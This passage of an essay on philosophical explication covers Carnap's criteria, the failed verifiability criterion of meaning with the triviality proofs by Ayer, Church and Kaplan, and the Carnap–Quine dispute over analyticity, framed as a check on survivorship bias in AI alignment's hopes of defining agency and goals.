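# Concepts that resisted formal definition, and whether the successes cited in AI alignment are a fair sample

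## What it means to make a concept precise, and how success is judged

Scientists, mathematicians and philosophers have often tried to give exact definitions to concepts that people use loosely. Some of these attempts became a permanent part of science. For example, physicists turned the loose idea that one thing is warmer than another into temperature, a number that anyone can read off a thermometer. Other attempts ran for decades and left no definition that anybody relies on. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, hope to define agency, goals and optimization mathematically, and they point to earlier successes with concepts such as computation, probability and causation. To count how many similar attempts failed and went unmentioned, we first have to decide what it means to make a concept precise and what counts as failing.

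The successes cited in AI alignment may reflect survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that passed some selection, usually the successes. Someone whose grandmother's refrigerator still runs after fifty years may conclude that factories used to build them better, but the refrigerators that broke in their third year were scrapped long ago. Definitions go through a similar selection, since students mostly meet the ones that worked. This doesn't mean that most attempts fail, but estimating the success rate requires finding the other attempts too.

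### Explication

The standard account of how to make a concept precise comes from the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. He called the process explication. To explicate a concept is to replace it with a more exact one that can serve the same purposes. Carnap called the original, vague concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum.

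The work has two steps. The first is to make the explicandum clear enough to work on, usually with examples of what one does and does not mean. One might mean "salt" as cooks use the word, not as chemists do, or "true" as applied to statements, not as in "a true friend". Carnap thought that philosophers very often skip this step and ask what causality, life or mind is before they have checked that the word is clear enough to support an investigation. The second step is to lay down rules for using the explicatum, often as a definition.

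Because the starting point is inexact, Carnap held that nobody can strictly call an explication right or wrong. One can only ask whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another, and for that Carnap gave four requirements:

1. Similarity: in most cases where people have used the explicandum, they can use the explicatum instead, though considerable differences are allowed.
2. Exactness: explicit rules govern its use and connect it to a system of other scientific concepts.
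3. Fruitfulness: it helps people to state many general truths, which are empirical laws for most concepts and theorems for logical ones.
4. Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

All four are matters of degree. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, notes that he did not mean the list to be exhaustive.

Carnap's favourite example was fish. The everyday word once covered animals that live in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept, which Carnap labelled *piscis*, that covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. They could have chosen an equally exact definition that was much closer to ordinary usage and included whales and seals. Carnap wrote that they never considered this because animals grouped only by living in water have few other properties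 in common, whereas those that meet the narrower definition share many, which lets biologists make far more general statements about them.

The concept of temperature departs further from ordinary usage. Something that feels warmer than another thing usually has a higher temperature, and Carnap required no more similarity than that. Suppose a man enters the same moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room will feel warmer to him the second time, even if the thermometer shows no change. People then say that the room only seemed warmer, not that the thermometer measures the wrong thing, so they now trust the exact concept over the one it replaced.

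The relative importance of these requirements is less clear than the list suggests. In 1963 Carnap wrote that greater precision was the only essential one. But the philosopher Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, observes that this does not fit Carnap's own example: *piscis* would be the better concept for zoology even if its boundaries were as vague as those of "fish". Carnap also knew of exact concepts that proved useless. Psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exactly described test, then dropped it when they failed to find the laws they expected to connect it with other quantities. Brun's reading seems better. It bears on every case that follows, because finding a definition that people can use is harder than writing an exact one, which is fairly easy.

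Similarity is also looser than it sounds. One might expect the new concept to cover at least some of the same things as the old one, but even that is too much to ask. In set theory, which builds numbers out of sets, Ernst Zermelo's definition identifies the number two with {{∅}} and John von Neumann's with {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set. These are different sets, so at most one of them could be what people meant by "two" all along, and mathematicians do not care, since arithmetic comes out the same either way. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the point general with the ordered pair (*x*, *y*), two objects taken in a definite order. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* recounts, Quine asked only one thing of a definition:

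if (*x*, *y*) = (*z*, *w*), then *x* = *z* and *y* = *w*.

Kazimierz Kuratowski defined the ordered pair of *x* and *y* as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. The first object is the one that belongs to both inner sets, and the second is whatever remains (if nothing remains, the two objects are the same). No one ever thought of a pair as a set of that shape, but the definition meets Quine's standard, which requires only that it do the job people wanted ordered pairs for.

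### How analysis differs

Philosophers have more often attempted conceptual analysis, the search for necessary and jointly sufficient conditions, which every case of a concept meets and nothing else does. Because the aim is to state what people already mean, one clear counterexample refutes a proposed definition. A counterexample is a case that the definition classifies differently from how competent users of the concept would. For example, "cold-blooded vertebrate with gills" fails as an analysis of what sailors once meant by "fish", because they counted whales as fish. As an explication, the same definition loses some similarity to the sailors' concept by excluding whales but gains much more in fruitfulness.

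Analysis also faces the paradox of analysis. If the defining conditions mean the same as the original concept, the definition appears to teach nothing; if they mean something different, it appears to be wrong. Explication avoids the paradox because it does not require sameness of meaning. Olsson (2017), in *Explicationist Epistemology and Epistemic Pluralism*, adds that an explication of knowledge is immune to the counterexamples that Edmund Gettier published in 1963 against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, recommends explication because experiments on people's intuitions about cases have weakened the authority of conceptual analysis, which relies on those intuitions, and the critics have rarely proposed a replacement.

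This kind of immunity to counterexamples is useful only if a proposal can still fail in other ways. If its defenders can dismiss every awkward case as a permitted difference, calling the definition an explication only protects it from criticism. A definition of hardness that classified diamonds as soft would fail by any standard. A departure from usage also needs to bring some benefit, which in zoology was a large body of general truths about fish. Without such a benefit, the counterexample still counts against the definition.

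### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson made the best-known objection to explication in a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap. He argued that philosophical puzzles arise from everyday concepts, so someone who answers them with an exact scientific concept has changed the subject. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

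Pinder (2018) illustrates the objection with an example in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that just one of them is wrong, so apparently the plate is neither. If we replace warm and cold with high and low temperature, the argument fails, because temperature need not match anyone's sensations and one of the two has misjudged it. But the replacement doesn't explain why the original argument looked sound, which is what the puzzled person wanted to know.

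Carnap replied in the same volume that natural language is like a crude pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that people make special tools for special purposes. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices, of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Carnap also doubted that puzzled people understand their own words as well as Strawson supposed. His example was Zeno's paradoxes, ancient arguments that seem to prove motion impossible. Zeno stated them in ordinary language, but it took the mathematics of limits and infinite series to find the faulty step.

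The pocketknife analogy is the weaker part of this reply. Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends explication, pointed out that the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, while Strawson's puzzled person does have a question about the everyday concept. The Zeno example is more convincing, because the new concepts did reveal what was wrong with the old reasoning. Pinder concludes that the objection holds against replacing a concept outright when the puzzle is about that concept, but that it doesn't affect many other uses of explication. When astronomers redefined "planet", for example, they wanted a principled way to sort celestial bodies, and no one was asking them to explain the ordinary idea.

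Brun likewise holds that the charge of "changing the subject" should be settled case by case. Botanists define "berry" to include bananas and aubergines but not strawberries, which is fine for botany but would be useless in a kitchen.

The charge matters in practice for AI alignment. Suppose someone proves that a system has no goals, under an exact definition of "goal". People who feared what the system might be trying to do can relax only if that definition covers what they feared.

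### Counterexamples and triviality proofs

A counterexample is one way to defeat a definition. The other is a triviality proof, which shows that the definition, as written, admits nearly everything or nearly nothing. Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher of science, found a short and famous proof of this kind in 1945, about what it is for evidence to confirm a hypothesis. Take three conditions that each sound harmless:

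- Evidence confirms whatever follows logically from it.
- If evidence confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms whatever follows from that hypothesis.
- If evidence confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms any stronger hypothesis from which that one follows.

Let *E* be any piece of evidence and *H* any hypothesis. *E* follows from itself, so *E* confirms *E*. The combined statement "*E* and *H*" is stronger than *E*, so by the third condition *E* confirms it. *H* follows from the combined statement, so by the second condition *E* confirms *H*. A report of rain in Oslo therefore confirms every hypothesis, including that the Moon is made of cheese.

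A counterexample depends on a judgement about a case, and someone defending an explication may accept the odd verdict for the sake of a better concept. That reply doesn't work against a triviality proof. If everything confirms everything, the word "confirms" distinguishes nothing and no interesting law can contain it, so there is no gain in fruitfulness to make up for the loss of similarity. Brun similarly holds that an ambiguous or inconsistent explicatum is never adequate, however well it does on Carnap's four requirements.

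Still, the proof defeats only the definition as written, and someone may find a way to repair it. Carnap traced Hempel's result to an ambiguity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of Hempel's conditions fit the idea that the evidence makes a hypothesis likely, while others fit the idea that the evidence makes it more likely than before. A triviality proof can therefore be very useful if it shows people that they had been treating two concepts as one.

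### Four outcomes

Neither kind of defeat fixes how an attempt ends, since people patch definitions, or keep them for some smaller job, or lose interest in ones that nobody ever refuted. Four outcomes, with one test for each, cover the possibilities well enough:

1. Adopted. People who work on the subject state the definition and get on with their work, without stopping to argue for it.
2. Adopted for a narrower use. Some field relies on the definition, but for a smaller job than its authors had in mind, and their original question is still open.
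3. Stalled. Two or more rival definitions have active defenders who reject one another's proposals, and a textbook could not give any of them as the standard one.
4. Abandoned. Hardly anyone still tries to defend or repair the definition.

This report grades each line of work on a concept as a whole, so ten patched versions of one formula count as one attempt rather than ten failures.

"Planet" is a clear case of the first outcome. By 2006 astronomers had found Eris, a body more massive than Pluto, and had no agreed way to decide whether it was a tenth planet. The International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet orbits the Sun, is massive enough for its gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This excluded Eris and Pluto and kept the other eight. Some planetary scientists have objected ever since, but a definition can be adopted without unanimous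 agreement. Mathematicians accept either of the two set-theoretic definitions of the number two, so that case is not stalled.

All four tests are relative to a purpose. *Piscis* succeeded completely as a concept for zoology, but it would have failed as an account of what fishmongers mean. Each definition is judged by the purpose its authors had when they proposed it. Otherwise almost any failure could later be counted as a success, once someone found a narrow enough use for the definition. In 1945 Carnap listed IQ as an explicatum for "higher intelligence". Psychologists still use the number, but people still dispute how much of intelligence it captures, so it belongs in the second group. It was a success for someone who wanted a standardized test score, but less of one for someone who wanted to know what intelligence is. Authors do not always say which of the two they are after, so some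 of the grades are open to argument.

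## The verifiability criterion of meaning, from the 1930s onward

In the 1920s a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists formed in Vienna around the philosopher Moritz Schlick. They called themselves the Vienna Circle, and Carnap became one of their leading members. They wanted philosophy to become as rigorous as science, and they thought the obstacle was metaphysics, by which they meant claims about a reality beyond all possible experience. A stock example was "The Absolute is perfect", where "the Absolute" is some philosophers' name for reality as a single whole.

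Philosophers had attacked metaphysics before. Immanuel Kant, for instance, held that the human mind cannot know whether metaphysical claims are true. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer, who attended the Circle's meetings in 1933, explained in the introduction to his anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959) that the Circle's attack was new because it held that metaphysical sentences are neither true nor false. On its view, a sentence can be true or false only if it is analytic or observation can test it. The truth of an analytic sentence, such as "Lions are carnivorous or they are not", depends only on the meanings of its words. Any other sentence might move people, as a poem does, but it has no literal meaning. The verifiability criterion was meant to specify exactly when observation can test a sentence.

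*Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents* (Uebel, 2019) separates two projects that the Vienna Circle often treated as one. In 1928 Carnap proposed a test for whether a sentence has meaning. In December 1929 Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose work had strongly influenced the group, made the stronger claim, in conversation with Schlick, that the meaning of a sentence is the method of verifying it. Carnap's project is easier, because one can tell that a sentence means something without stating everything it means, but it still proved very hard to complete.

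### Proof and refutation by observation

Nobody in the Circle required that anyone had made the relevant observation. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the book that popularized these ideas in English, gave the example of mountains on the far side of the Moon. No rocket could take him there to look, but he knew what observations would settle whether the mountains existed. Hempel later defined an observation sentence as one that asserts that a specifically named object has, or lacks, a property that a person could observe directly in suitable circumstances. "The largest dinosaur in New York's Museum of Natural History had a blue tongue" qualifies, even though nobody will ever observe the tongue.

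The strictest criterion required complete verifiability. It defined an empirically meaningful sentence as one that is not analytic and follows logically from some finite, consistent set of observation sentences. This excludes the laws of science. "All bodies expand when heated" covers an unlimited number of cases, so no finite set of observations can prove it. Schlick accepted this consequence and called laws instructions for forming statements. Ayer interpreted this as the view that laws are an important type of nonsense, and he dismissed "important" as a hedge. Carnap gave up the strict version around 1931.

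The criterion also gives meaning to some sentences but not to their denials. "There is a unicorn" has meaning because one sighting would prove it. "There are no unicorns" has none because it is a universal claim, which no finite number of observations could prove. But if it makes sense to call a sentence true, it must also make sense to call it false, so its denial must have meaning too.

Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher who criticized the Circle from outside, asked instead whether observation could refute a statement. He wanted to separate science from everything else, including mathematics, and did not claim that the rest was meaningless. Used as a criterion of meaning, falsifiability counts laws as meaningful, because one heated body that failed to expand would refute the law that all bodies expand when heated. It excludes claims of existence such as "There are abominable snowmen",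 because one might always be hiding where nobody has searched. Yet the denial of that claim passes, since finding a snowman would refute it. Sentences that are partly nonsense can also pass, as "All swans are white and the Absolute is perfect" does because a black swan would refute it.

Another version of the criterion accepts a sentence if observation could either prove or refute it. This version handles both simple laws and simple existence claims, and it treats a sentence and its denial alike. The criterion was meant to protect science from metaphysics, but this version also excludes statements from ordinary chemistry and physics. It fails for sentences that combine "all" and "some", such as "For every substance there is a solvent", because proving this would require checking every substance, and refuting it would require a substance that no possible solvent dissolves. *Ayer on the criterion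 of verifiability* (2004) adds "Most ravens are black" and statements about electrons, which nobody can observe directly.

### Ayer's two attempts

In 1936 Ayer proposed that observation need only be relevant to a statement's truth. More precisely, a statement passes if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises do not entail on their own. This was an improvement because scientists rely on other premises when they test a hypothesis. Hempel's example was the claim that the agent of tuberculosis is rod-shaped. We need other premises, including a theory of how microscopes work, to predict from this claim that someone will see rods through a microscope.

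But Ayer put no limit on the other premises. For any statement *S* and any observation statement *O*, the extra premise can be "If *S* then *O*". From "The Absolute is lazy" and "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white", it follows that this is white. The second premise alone does not entail that conclusion, so "The Absolute is lazy" passes the test. The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin noticed the problem within a few years, and Ayer fully conceded the point in the second edition (1946).

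The argument has a small gap, because for some *S* the premise "If *S* then *O*" might entail *O* by itself. The philosopher David Lewis closed the gap in 1988, as Blumson (2020) recounts in *Relevance and Verification*. In classical logic a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so not-*S* entails "If *S* then *O*". Suppose that "If *S* then *O*" entails *O* for every observation statement *O*. Then not-*S* entails every observation statement, including both "It is light" and "It is dark". That makes not-*S* a contradiction and *S* a logical truth. So every statement passes except the logical truths, which Ayer already counted as meaningful, and the criterion therefore rules out nothing as nonsense.

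Ayer had used almost the same wording in the book to argue that "God exists" is not even a hypothesis, because no observation statement follows from it with the help of other premises. But his own definition allows the premise "If God exists, this is white", which together with "God exists" entails the observation statement "This is white".

His 1946 version restricted the extra premises:

- A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with one or more observation statements it entails a further observation statement that they do not entail alone.
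- A statement is indirectly verifiable if, together with certain other premises, it entails a directly verifiable statement that they do not entail alone. Each of those premises must be analytic, directly verifiable, or already shown independently to be indirectly verifiable.

A non-analytic statement now has meaning only if it is verifiable in one of these ways. Ayer allowed analytic premises so that scientists could use a "dictionary" to connect words like "electron" with things people can observe. The restriction does block his earlier example, "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white." Combining that sentence with observation statements never yields a new observation statement, so it can't serve as a directly verifiable premise.

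### Church's proof

The American logician Alonzo Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review of the second edition, showed that the new version was almost as permissive as the old. His proof assumes only that there are three observation statements, none of which entails either of the others. Let *O₁* be "The kettle is hot", *O₂* "The cup is white" and *O₃* "The bell is ringing". Let *S* be any statement whatever, and write ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". Now form the statement *D*:

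(¬*O₁* ∧ *O₂*) ∨ (*O₃* ∧ ¬*S*)

If *S* is "The Absolute is lazy", then *D* is "Either the kettle is not hot and the cup is white, or the bell is ringing and the Absolute is not lazy."

1. *D* is directly verifiable. Add *O₁*, that the kettle is hot. This rules out the first half of *D*, so the second half must be true, and the bell is ringing. *O₁* alone does not entail that. So *D*, with the help of an observation statement, has produced a new one.
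2. Now add *S* to *D* instead. *S* rules out the second half, so the first half must be true, and the cup is white. If *D* does not entail *O₂* by itself, then *S* has produced an observation statement with the help of a directly verifiable premise. *S* is therefore indirectly verifiable.
3. Suppose instead that *D* does entail *O₂* by itself. An "or" statement entails only what both of its halves entail, so *O₃* ∧ ¬*S* must entail *O₂*. But *O₃* alone does not entail *O₂*. So ¬*S*, with the help of the observation statement *O₃*, has produced a new one, and ¬*S* is directly verifiable.

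Either *D* entails *O₂* or it doesn't, so under the criterion, for every statement, either it or its denial is meaningful. If the denial of a meaningful statement must also be meaningful, then every statement is meaningful.

Metaphysical statements pass especially easily. Step 3 applies only if "The Absolute is not lazy", combined with the statement that a bell is ringing, entails anything about the colour of a cup. It does not, so "The Absolute is lazy" passes at step 2. If the proof is run again with the denial in place of *S*, the denial passes too.

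A defender might answer that the rules of logic govern only sentences that are true or false. If "The Absolute is lazy" is neither, nobody can deduce anything from a compound that contains it. Hempel came to accept this reply to his own objections about mixed sentences like the one about swans. But it doesn't rescue Ayer's criterion, because anyone applying the criterion to *S* would first have to know whether *S* has a truth value or is meaningless, which is what the criterion was supposed to determine.

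### From sentences to languages

Hempel surveyed these attempts in a 1950 essay, which Ayer reprinted in *Logical Positivism*. Hempel thought it useless to keep looking for a criterion based on a logical relation between single sentences of ordinary language and observation sentences. Every such criterion had admitted too much or too little, and some had done both. Ordinary grammar was part of the trouble, because it lets anyone attach "and the Absolute is perfect" to a meaningful sentence.

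Instead he suggested, following Carnap's work in the 1930s, specifying an artificial language that could not express the unwanted sentences. Its vocabulary would consist of logical words, words for observable properties, and any words definable from these. A sentence would have meaning if it could be translated into that language. "All" and "some" cause no difficulty because they are logical words, and "The Absolute is perfect" is excluded because "the Absolute" cannot be defined in the permitted vocabulary.

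This time the difficulty was defining temperature, section 1's model of successful explication. The obvious definition is that an object has a temperature of *c* degrees if and only if this conditional is true: if a thermometer touches the object, the thermometer reads *c*. But a classical conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so under this definition an object that no thermometer is touching has every temperature at once. The same problem arises with "magnetic", "intelligent" and any other word for how a thing would react under certain conditions.

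Carnap's solution was to put the condition first, as in "if a thermometer touches an object, then the object's temperature is *c* if and only if the thermometer reads *c*." He called this a reduction sentence. It leaves the temperature of untouched objects open, but scientists can specify more of the word's meaning by adding reduction sentences for other instruments. Hempel doubted that this would work for more abstract terms such as "electric field", since observable conditions can be given only for the presence of fairly simple fields. He therefore admitted whole theories into the language, provided that some of their consequences could be translated into observational terms. By 1959 he no longer thought that the notion of translation was clear enough for this purpose.

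### Carnap's last criterion and Kaplan's counterexamples

In 1956 Carnap tried again, this time testing the terms of a theory rather than its sentences. Kaplan sets out the definition in *Significance and Analyticity*, which he read at a conference in 1959 and published in 1975. It starts with a scientific theory and rules that connect some of its terms with observation. A theoretical term passes if it is the only non-logical term in some sentence that helps us derive an observation sentence we could not derive without it. In the derivation, we may also use the theory, the connecting rules, and one other sentence built from terms that have already passed, as long as everything together is consistent. The first terms to pass must do so without help from others.

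The definition gives sensible results in simple cases. Suppose a theory contains the terms "magnetized" and "radioactive", and rules that magnetized things attract iron filings and radioactive things make a counter click. Both terms pass. Now suppose the theory also contains the postulate that a thing has an entelechy if and only if it has a vital force. Some biologists once used these words for whatever makes living things alive, and Hempel cited them as typical pseudo-science. "Entelechy" fails because nothing connects it with the rest of the theory.

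Kaplan's first counterexample gets "entelechy" through by adding definitions. With the example filled in as above, they are:

- *x* is *D₁* if *x* has an entelechy and something is magnetized.
- *x* is *D₂* if the following holds: if *x* has an entelechy, then something is radioactive.

"Everything is *D₁*" implies that something is magnetized and therefore attracts filings, so *D₁* passes. We can now use *D₁* to test *D₂*. "Something is *D₁*" implies that something has an entelechy. Together with "Everything is *D₂*", this implies that something is radioactive and so a counter clicks, so *D₂* passes. Finally, "Something is *D₂*" and "Everything has an entelechy" together imply that something is radioactive and a counter clicks, so "entelechy" passes. Yet definitions only introduce abbreviations, and nobody has learned anything new about the world.

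Carnap had applied his criterion only to a theory's undefined terms, which seems to answer the objection. Kaplan replied that we can add the same formulas to the theory as postulates about new undefined terms. Another of Carnap's proposals implies that the enlarged theory would have no more factual content than the original.

The second counterexample does the reverse. If we replace "magnetized" everywhere in the theory with "alpha and beta", two new terms that never occur apart, the theory makes exactly the same predictions. But "Everything is alpha" no longer implies that anything attracts filings unless something is also beta. We may not use "beta" until it has passed, and it can't pass without "alpha", so neither term passes. By splitting terms this way, Kaplan turned a small theory whose main terms all passed into one where none did, though he only sketched the proof. Together the two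 examples are very damaging, because they show that Carnap's verdict depends on how someone writes a theory down, even when its content stays the same.

### Later repairs

Philosophers kept trying to repair Ayer's criterion. Blumson lists about two dozen publications on it between 1950 and 2003, including revisions and criticisms, and finds no consensus that any revision works. Crispin Wright, a British philosopher, took up the problem in 1986 and again in 1989. Lewis suggested in 1988 that Ayer had been trying to pick out the statements that are partly about observation, which shifted the difficulty to defining what a statement is about.

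Blumson's own defence switches to relevant logic, in which a conditional is true only if its first part has some bearing on its second. One therefore cannot infer "If *S* then *O*" merely because *S* is false, which blocks the step Lewis used to complete the triviality proof. But the switch also requires us to give up some very familiar inferences, such as inferring "*B*" from "*A* or *B*" and "not *A*". Blumson also grants that the first half of the proof, which Ayer himself gave, still works in many relevant logics. This seems to leave "The Absolute is lazy" among the meaningful statements, even if the criterion no longer admits everything.

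Carnap has had defenders too. Justus, who also recommends Carnap's method of explication, defended Carnap's work on the criterion in 2014. In *Carnap on Empirical Significance*, Lutz (2014) thinks one of Carnap's three approaches succeeded, but he gives up the 1956 criterion, which he considers almost trivial.

### Whether the criterion passes its own test

Another objection, which needs no symbolic logic, is that the criterion seems to be meaningless by its own standard. Under the criterion, a sentence has meaning only if it is analytic or observation can test it. The criterion itself does not look analytic, and it is hard to think of an observation that would test it. One could read it as a hypothesis about how people use the word "meaning", but then it is false, because people often call metaphysical sentences meaningful.

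Wittgenstein accepted a similar conclusion about his own early book, the *Tractatus*. He told readers to climb its sentences like a ladder and then throw the ladder away. Ayer thought this failed because a sentence that states nothing cannot state something true.

The better reply is that the criterion was a proposal. Ayer called it a definition in 1946, and Hempel called it an explication in Carnap's sense, which is neither true nor false. Hempel added that it was not arbitrary, because it had to stay reasonably close to what people already accept as an intelligible assertion and contribute to a systematic account of scientific knowledge.

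Treating the criterion as a proposal does answer the objection, but it makes the criterion much less useful against metaphysicians, who can reject it. Ayer admitted that they probably would, and that to defeat them one would have to examine their arguments one at a time. It also makes the triviality proofs more serious, since the reason to accept a proposal is that it is useful.

### What survived

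In his 1959 remarks, Hempel concluded that observation bears on single sentences only through whole systems of statements, roughly theories. He also gave up the sharp line between sense and nonsense, which he said had "lost its promise and fertility as an explicandum". He preferred questions of degree: how simple a theory is, how much it explains and predicts, and how well the evidence confirms it. The attempts to make confirmation and explanation exact have their own histories.

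The informal question behind the criterion also survived. Ayer imagined a dispute over whether Goya painted a certain picture, which experts can settle by comparing it with known works. If they then disagree about whether the picture is ultimately material or an idea in someone's mind, no comparison will help them. One can see this difference and suspect the second dispute without defining verifiability. Ayer said the Circle's members went on using the principle before anyone had formulated it properly, because its general meaning seemed clear enough.

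The criterion's proponents wanted a formal test that would exclude metaphysics and keep science, not just a useful question, but no version achieved this. The outcome is "abandoned" on the scale in section 1. A few specialists still work on repairs, so someone could argue for "stalled", but Hempel had given up the project by 1959 and hardly anyone has tried to revive it as a test of what makes sense. The criterion also relied on distinguishing analytic sentences, which it exempted, from all others, and by the early 1950s Quine was arguing that nobody had managed to say what "analytic" means either.

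## Analyticity, from Carnap and Quine to the present

The verifiability criterion exempted analytic sentences from testing by observation, so the people who relied on it needed to say which sentences are analytic. Philosophers describe analytic sentences as true in virtue of meaning. The usual example is "All bachelors are unmarried", which nobody has to check by observation. A sentence whose truth also depends on how the world is, such as "All bachelors are lonely", is synthetic.

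According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, many philosophers have hoped that analyticity would explain why the claims of logic, mathematics and much of philosophy seem necessary, and why people seem to know them without observation. The Vienna Circle badly needed this explanation because its members thought all other knowledge came from experience.

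Kant held that an analytic judgement attributes to its subject only what the subject's concept already contains. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, objected that "contains" is a metaphor, and he divided analytic sentences into two classes. "No unmarried man is married" is a logical truth, which stays true whatever "man" and "married" mean, as long as "no" and "un-" keep their meanings. "No bachelor is married" is not a logical truth, since it would be false if "bachelor" meant "husband", but it becomes one if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". Nearly all the difficulty in defining analyticity has come from this second class.

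### Carnap's two definitions

In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947) Carnap offered a definition for artificial languages with explicit rules. A state-description settles, for every simple statement in the language, whether it is true or false, so it completely describes one way things might be. A sentence is analytic if it is true in every state-description. Take a language with one name, "Jack", and two predicates, "bachelor" and "married". It has four state-descriptions:

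| State-description | Jack is a bachelor | Jack is married | If Jack is a bachelor, he is not married |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false |
| 2 | true | false | true |
| 3 | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | true |

"Jack is married or he is not" is true in all four state-descriptions, so it is analytic. The sentence in the last column is false in the first, so it is synthetic. This happens because the definition treats the simple statements as independent, which allows a married bachelor. Quine concluded that the definition captured logical truth at best. He added that Carnap knew this and had designed state-descriptions mainly for his work on probability.

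Carnap (1952), in *Meaning Postulates*, repaired the definition by adding rules about particular words, called meaning postulates. The rule for "bachelor" is "For every *x*, if *x* is a bachelor, then *x* is not married". A sentence is now analytic if it follows logically from the meaning postulates, or equivalently if it is true in every state-description that satisfies them. The postulate removes the first state-description, and the sentence about Jack is true in the other three. If we add a second name, there are sixteen state-descriptions, and the postulate leaves nine.

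Relations need postulates too, because the 1947 definition allows a state-description in which *a* is warmer than *b* and *b* is warmer than *a*. Carnap postulated that "warmer" is transitive (if *a* is warmer than *b* and *b* than *c*, then *a* is warmer than *c*) and that nothing is warmer than itself. If *a* and *b* were each warmer than the other, the first postulate would make *a* warmer than itself, which the second forbids.

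Carnap held that choosing postulates is a matter of decision, not knowledge. Suppose someone building a language wants a predicate for ravens. He doesn't need to study how English speakers use "raven" to find out whether a white bird could count as one. He decides whether the predicate's meaning should exclude anything that isn't black, and if so, he adds "All ravens are black" as a postulate.

Keeping facts out of the postulates sometimes takes work. Section 2 described reduction sentences, which tie a word like "temperature" to the readings of an instrument. Suppose one such sentence is "an object is at 50 degrees if a mercury thermometer touching it reads 50," and another is "an object is not at 50 degrees if an electrical thermometer touching it reads anything other than 50." Together they imply that whenever a mercury thermometer reads 50, an electrical thermometer touching the same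 object does too, which is a claim about the world. Carnap instead adopted the weaker postulate that *if* the instruments agree in this way, then both sentences hold, which implies nothing about what any thermometer will read.

### Quine's argument

Carnap proposed the meaning postulates a year after Quine's paper appeared, partly in answer to it. Quine went through the available explanations of "analytic" and argued that each relied on something at least as unclear. One explanation is that a sentence is analytic if its denial contradicts itself. "Some unmarried men are married" is a contradiction in the strict logical sense, but "Some bachelors are married" contradicts itself only in a broader sense that takes account of what "bachelor" means. Someone who doesn't understand "analytic" won't understand that broader sense either.

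Synonymy looks more promising, since a sentence in the second class becomes a logical truth when we replace words with their synonyms, but we then have to explain what makes two expressions synonymous. A dictionary definition of "bachelor" as "unmarried man" can't explain this, because the lexicographer is reporting that speakers already used the two expressions alike. Quine thought that explication also depends on earlier synonymies, because it has to preserve a word's use in the contexts where the word already works well. His one exception was a new abbreviation, which means the same as the longer expression because someone introduced it for that purpose.

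Quine considered the proposal that two expressions are synonymous if swapping them never turns a truth into a falsehood. He set aside trivial failures, such as "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters", and argued that the strength of the test depends on the language. The test is too weak in a language that can only state which things have which properties. If exactly the same animals have hearts and kidneys, we can always swap "creature with a heart" for "creature with a kidney" in such a language, even though the two differ in meaning.

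We can strengthen the substitution test by adding the word "necessarily". "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true. If swapping in "unmarried men" preserves truth, then "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men" is also true. The same kind of swap gives a falsehood with "Necessarily, all and only creatures with hearts are creatures with kidneys". These results are right, but only if adding "necessarily" to a sentence produces a truth exactly when the sentence is analytic. We therefore have to understand "analytic" before we can understand the test. Quine said the argument was not flatly circular but something like it, and compared it to a closed curve in space.

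That left artificial languages, where a rule can list the analytic sentences. Quine replied that we learn from such a list which sentences are labelled analytic but not what the label means, and that we could just as well call them the *K* sentences. Calling them true by the language's "semantical rules" doesn't help either, because only the heading on the page distinguishes those rules from other true statements. In the 1961 edition he added that asking which truths are really postulates is like asking which points in Ohio are starting points.

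Carnap's own theorems give Quine some support here. Let *c*(*h*, *e*) be the degree to which evidence *e* confirms hypothesis *h*, let *P* be the meaning postulates taken together, and let *c*′ be the measure for the language that includes them. Carnap showed that

*c*′(*h*, *e*) = *c*(*h*, *P* and *e*).

A meaning postulate therefore has the same effect as a piece of evidence that nobody ever gives up. The calculation comes out the same whether "All ravens are black" is part of the meaning of "raven" or merely a fact that everyone takes for granted. The difference lies in what the language's author intended, which the formalism doesn't represent.

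Quine's argument ends with the theory that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. On this theory, two statements are synonymous when the same observations count for and against them, and an analytic statement is one that every possible observation confirms. Quine objected that people never test a statement alone. When a prediction fails, they can reject the hypothesis, blame the instrument or even plead hallucination, so they can keep any statement if they change enough others. He also thought that no statement is immune to revision. People had even proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, that either a statement or its denial is true, to simplify quantum mechanics. In his view, we are more reluctant to give up some statements than others, but only by degree, and no boundary separates analytic statements from the rest.

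### The replies of the 1950s

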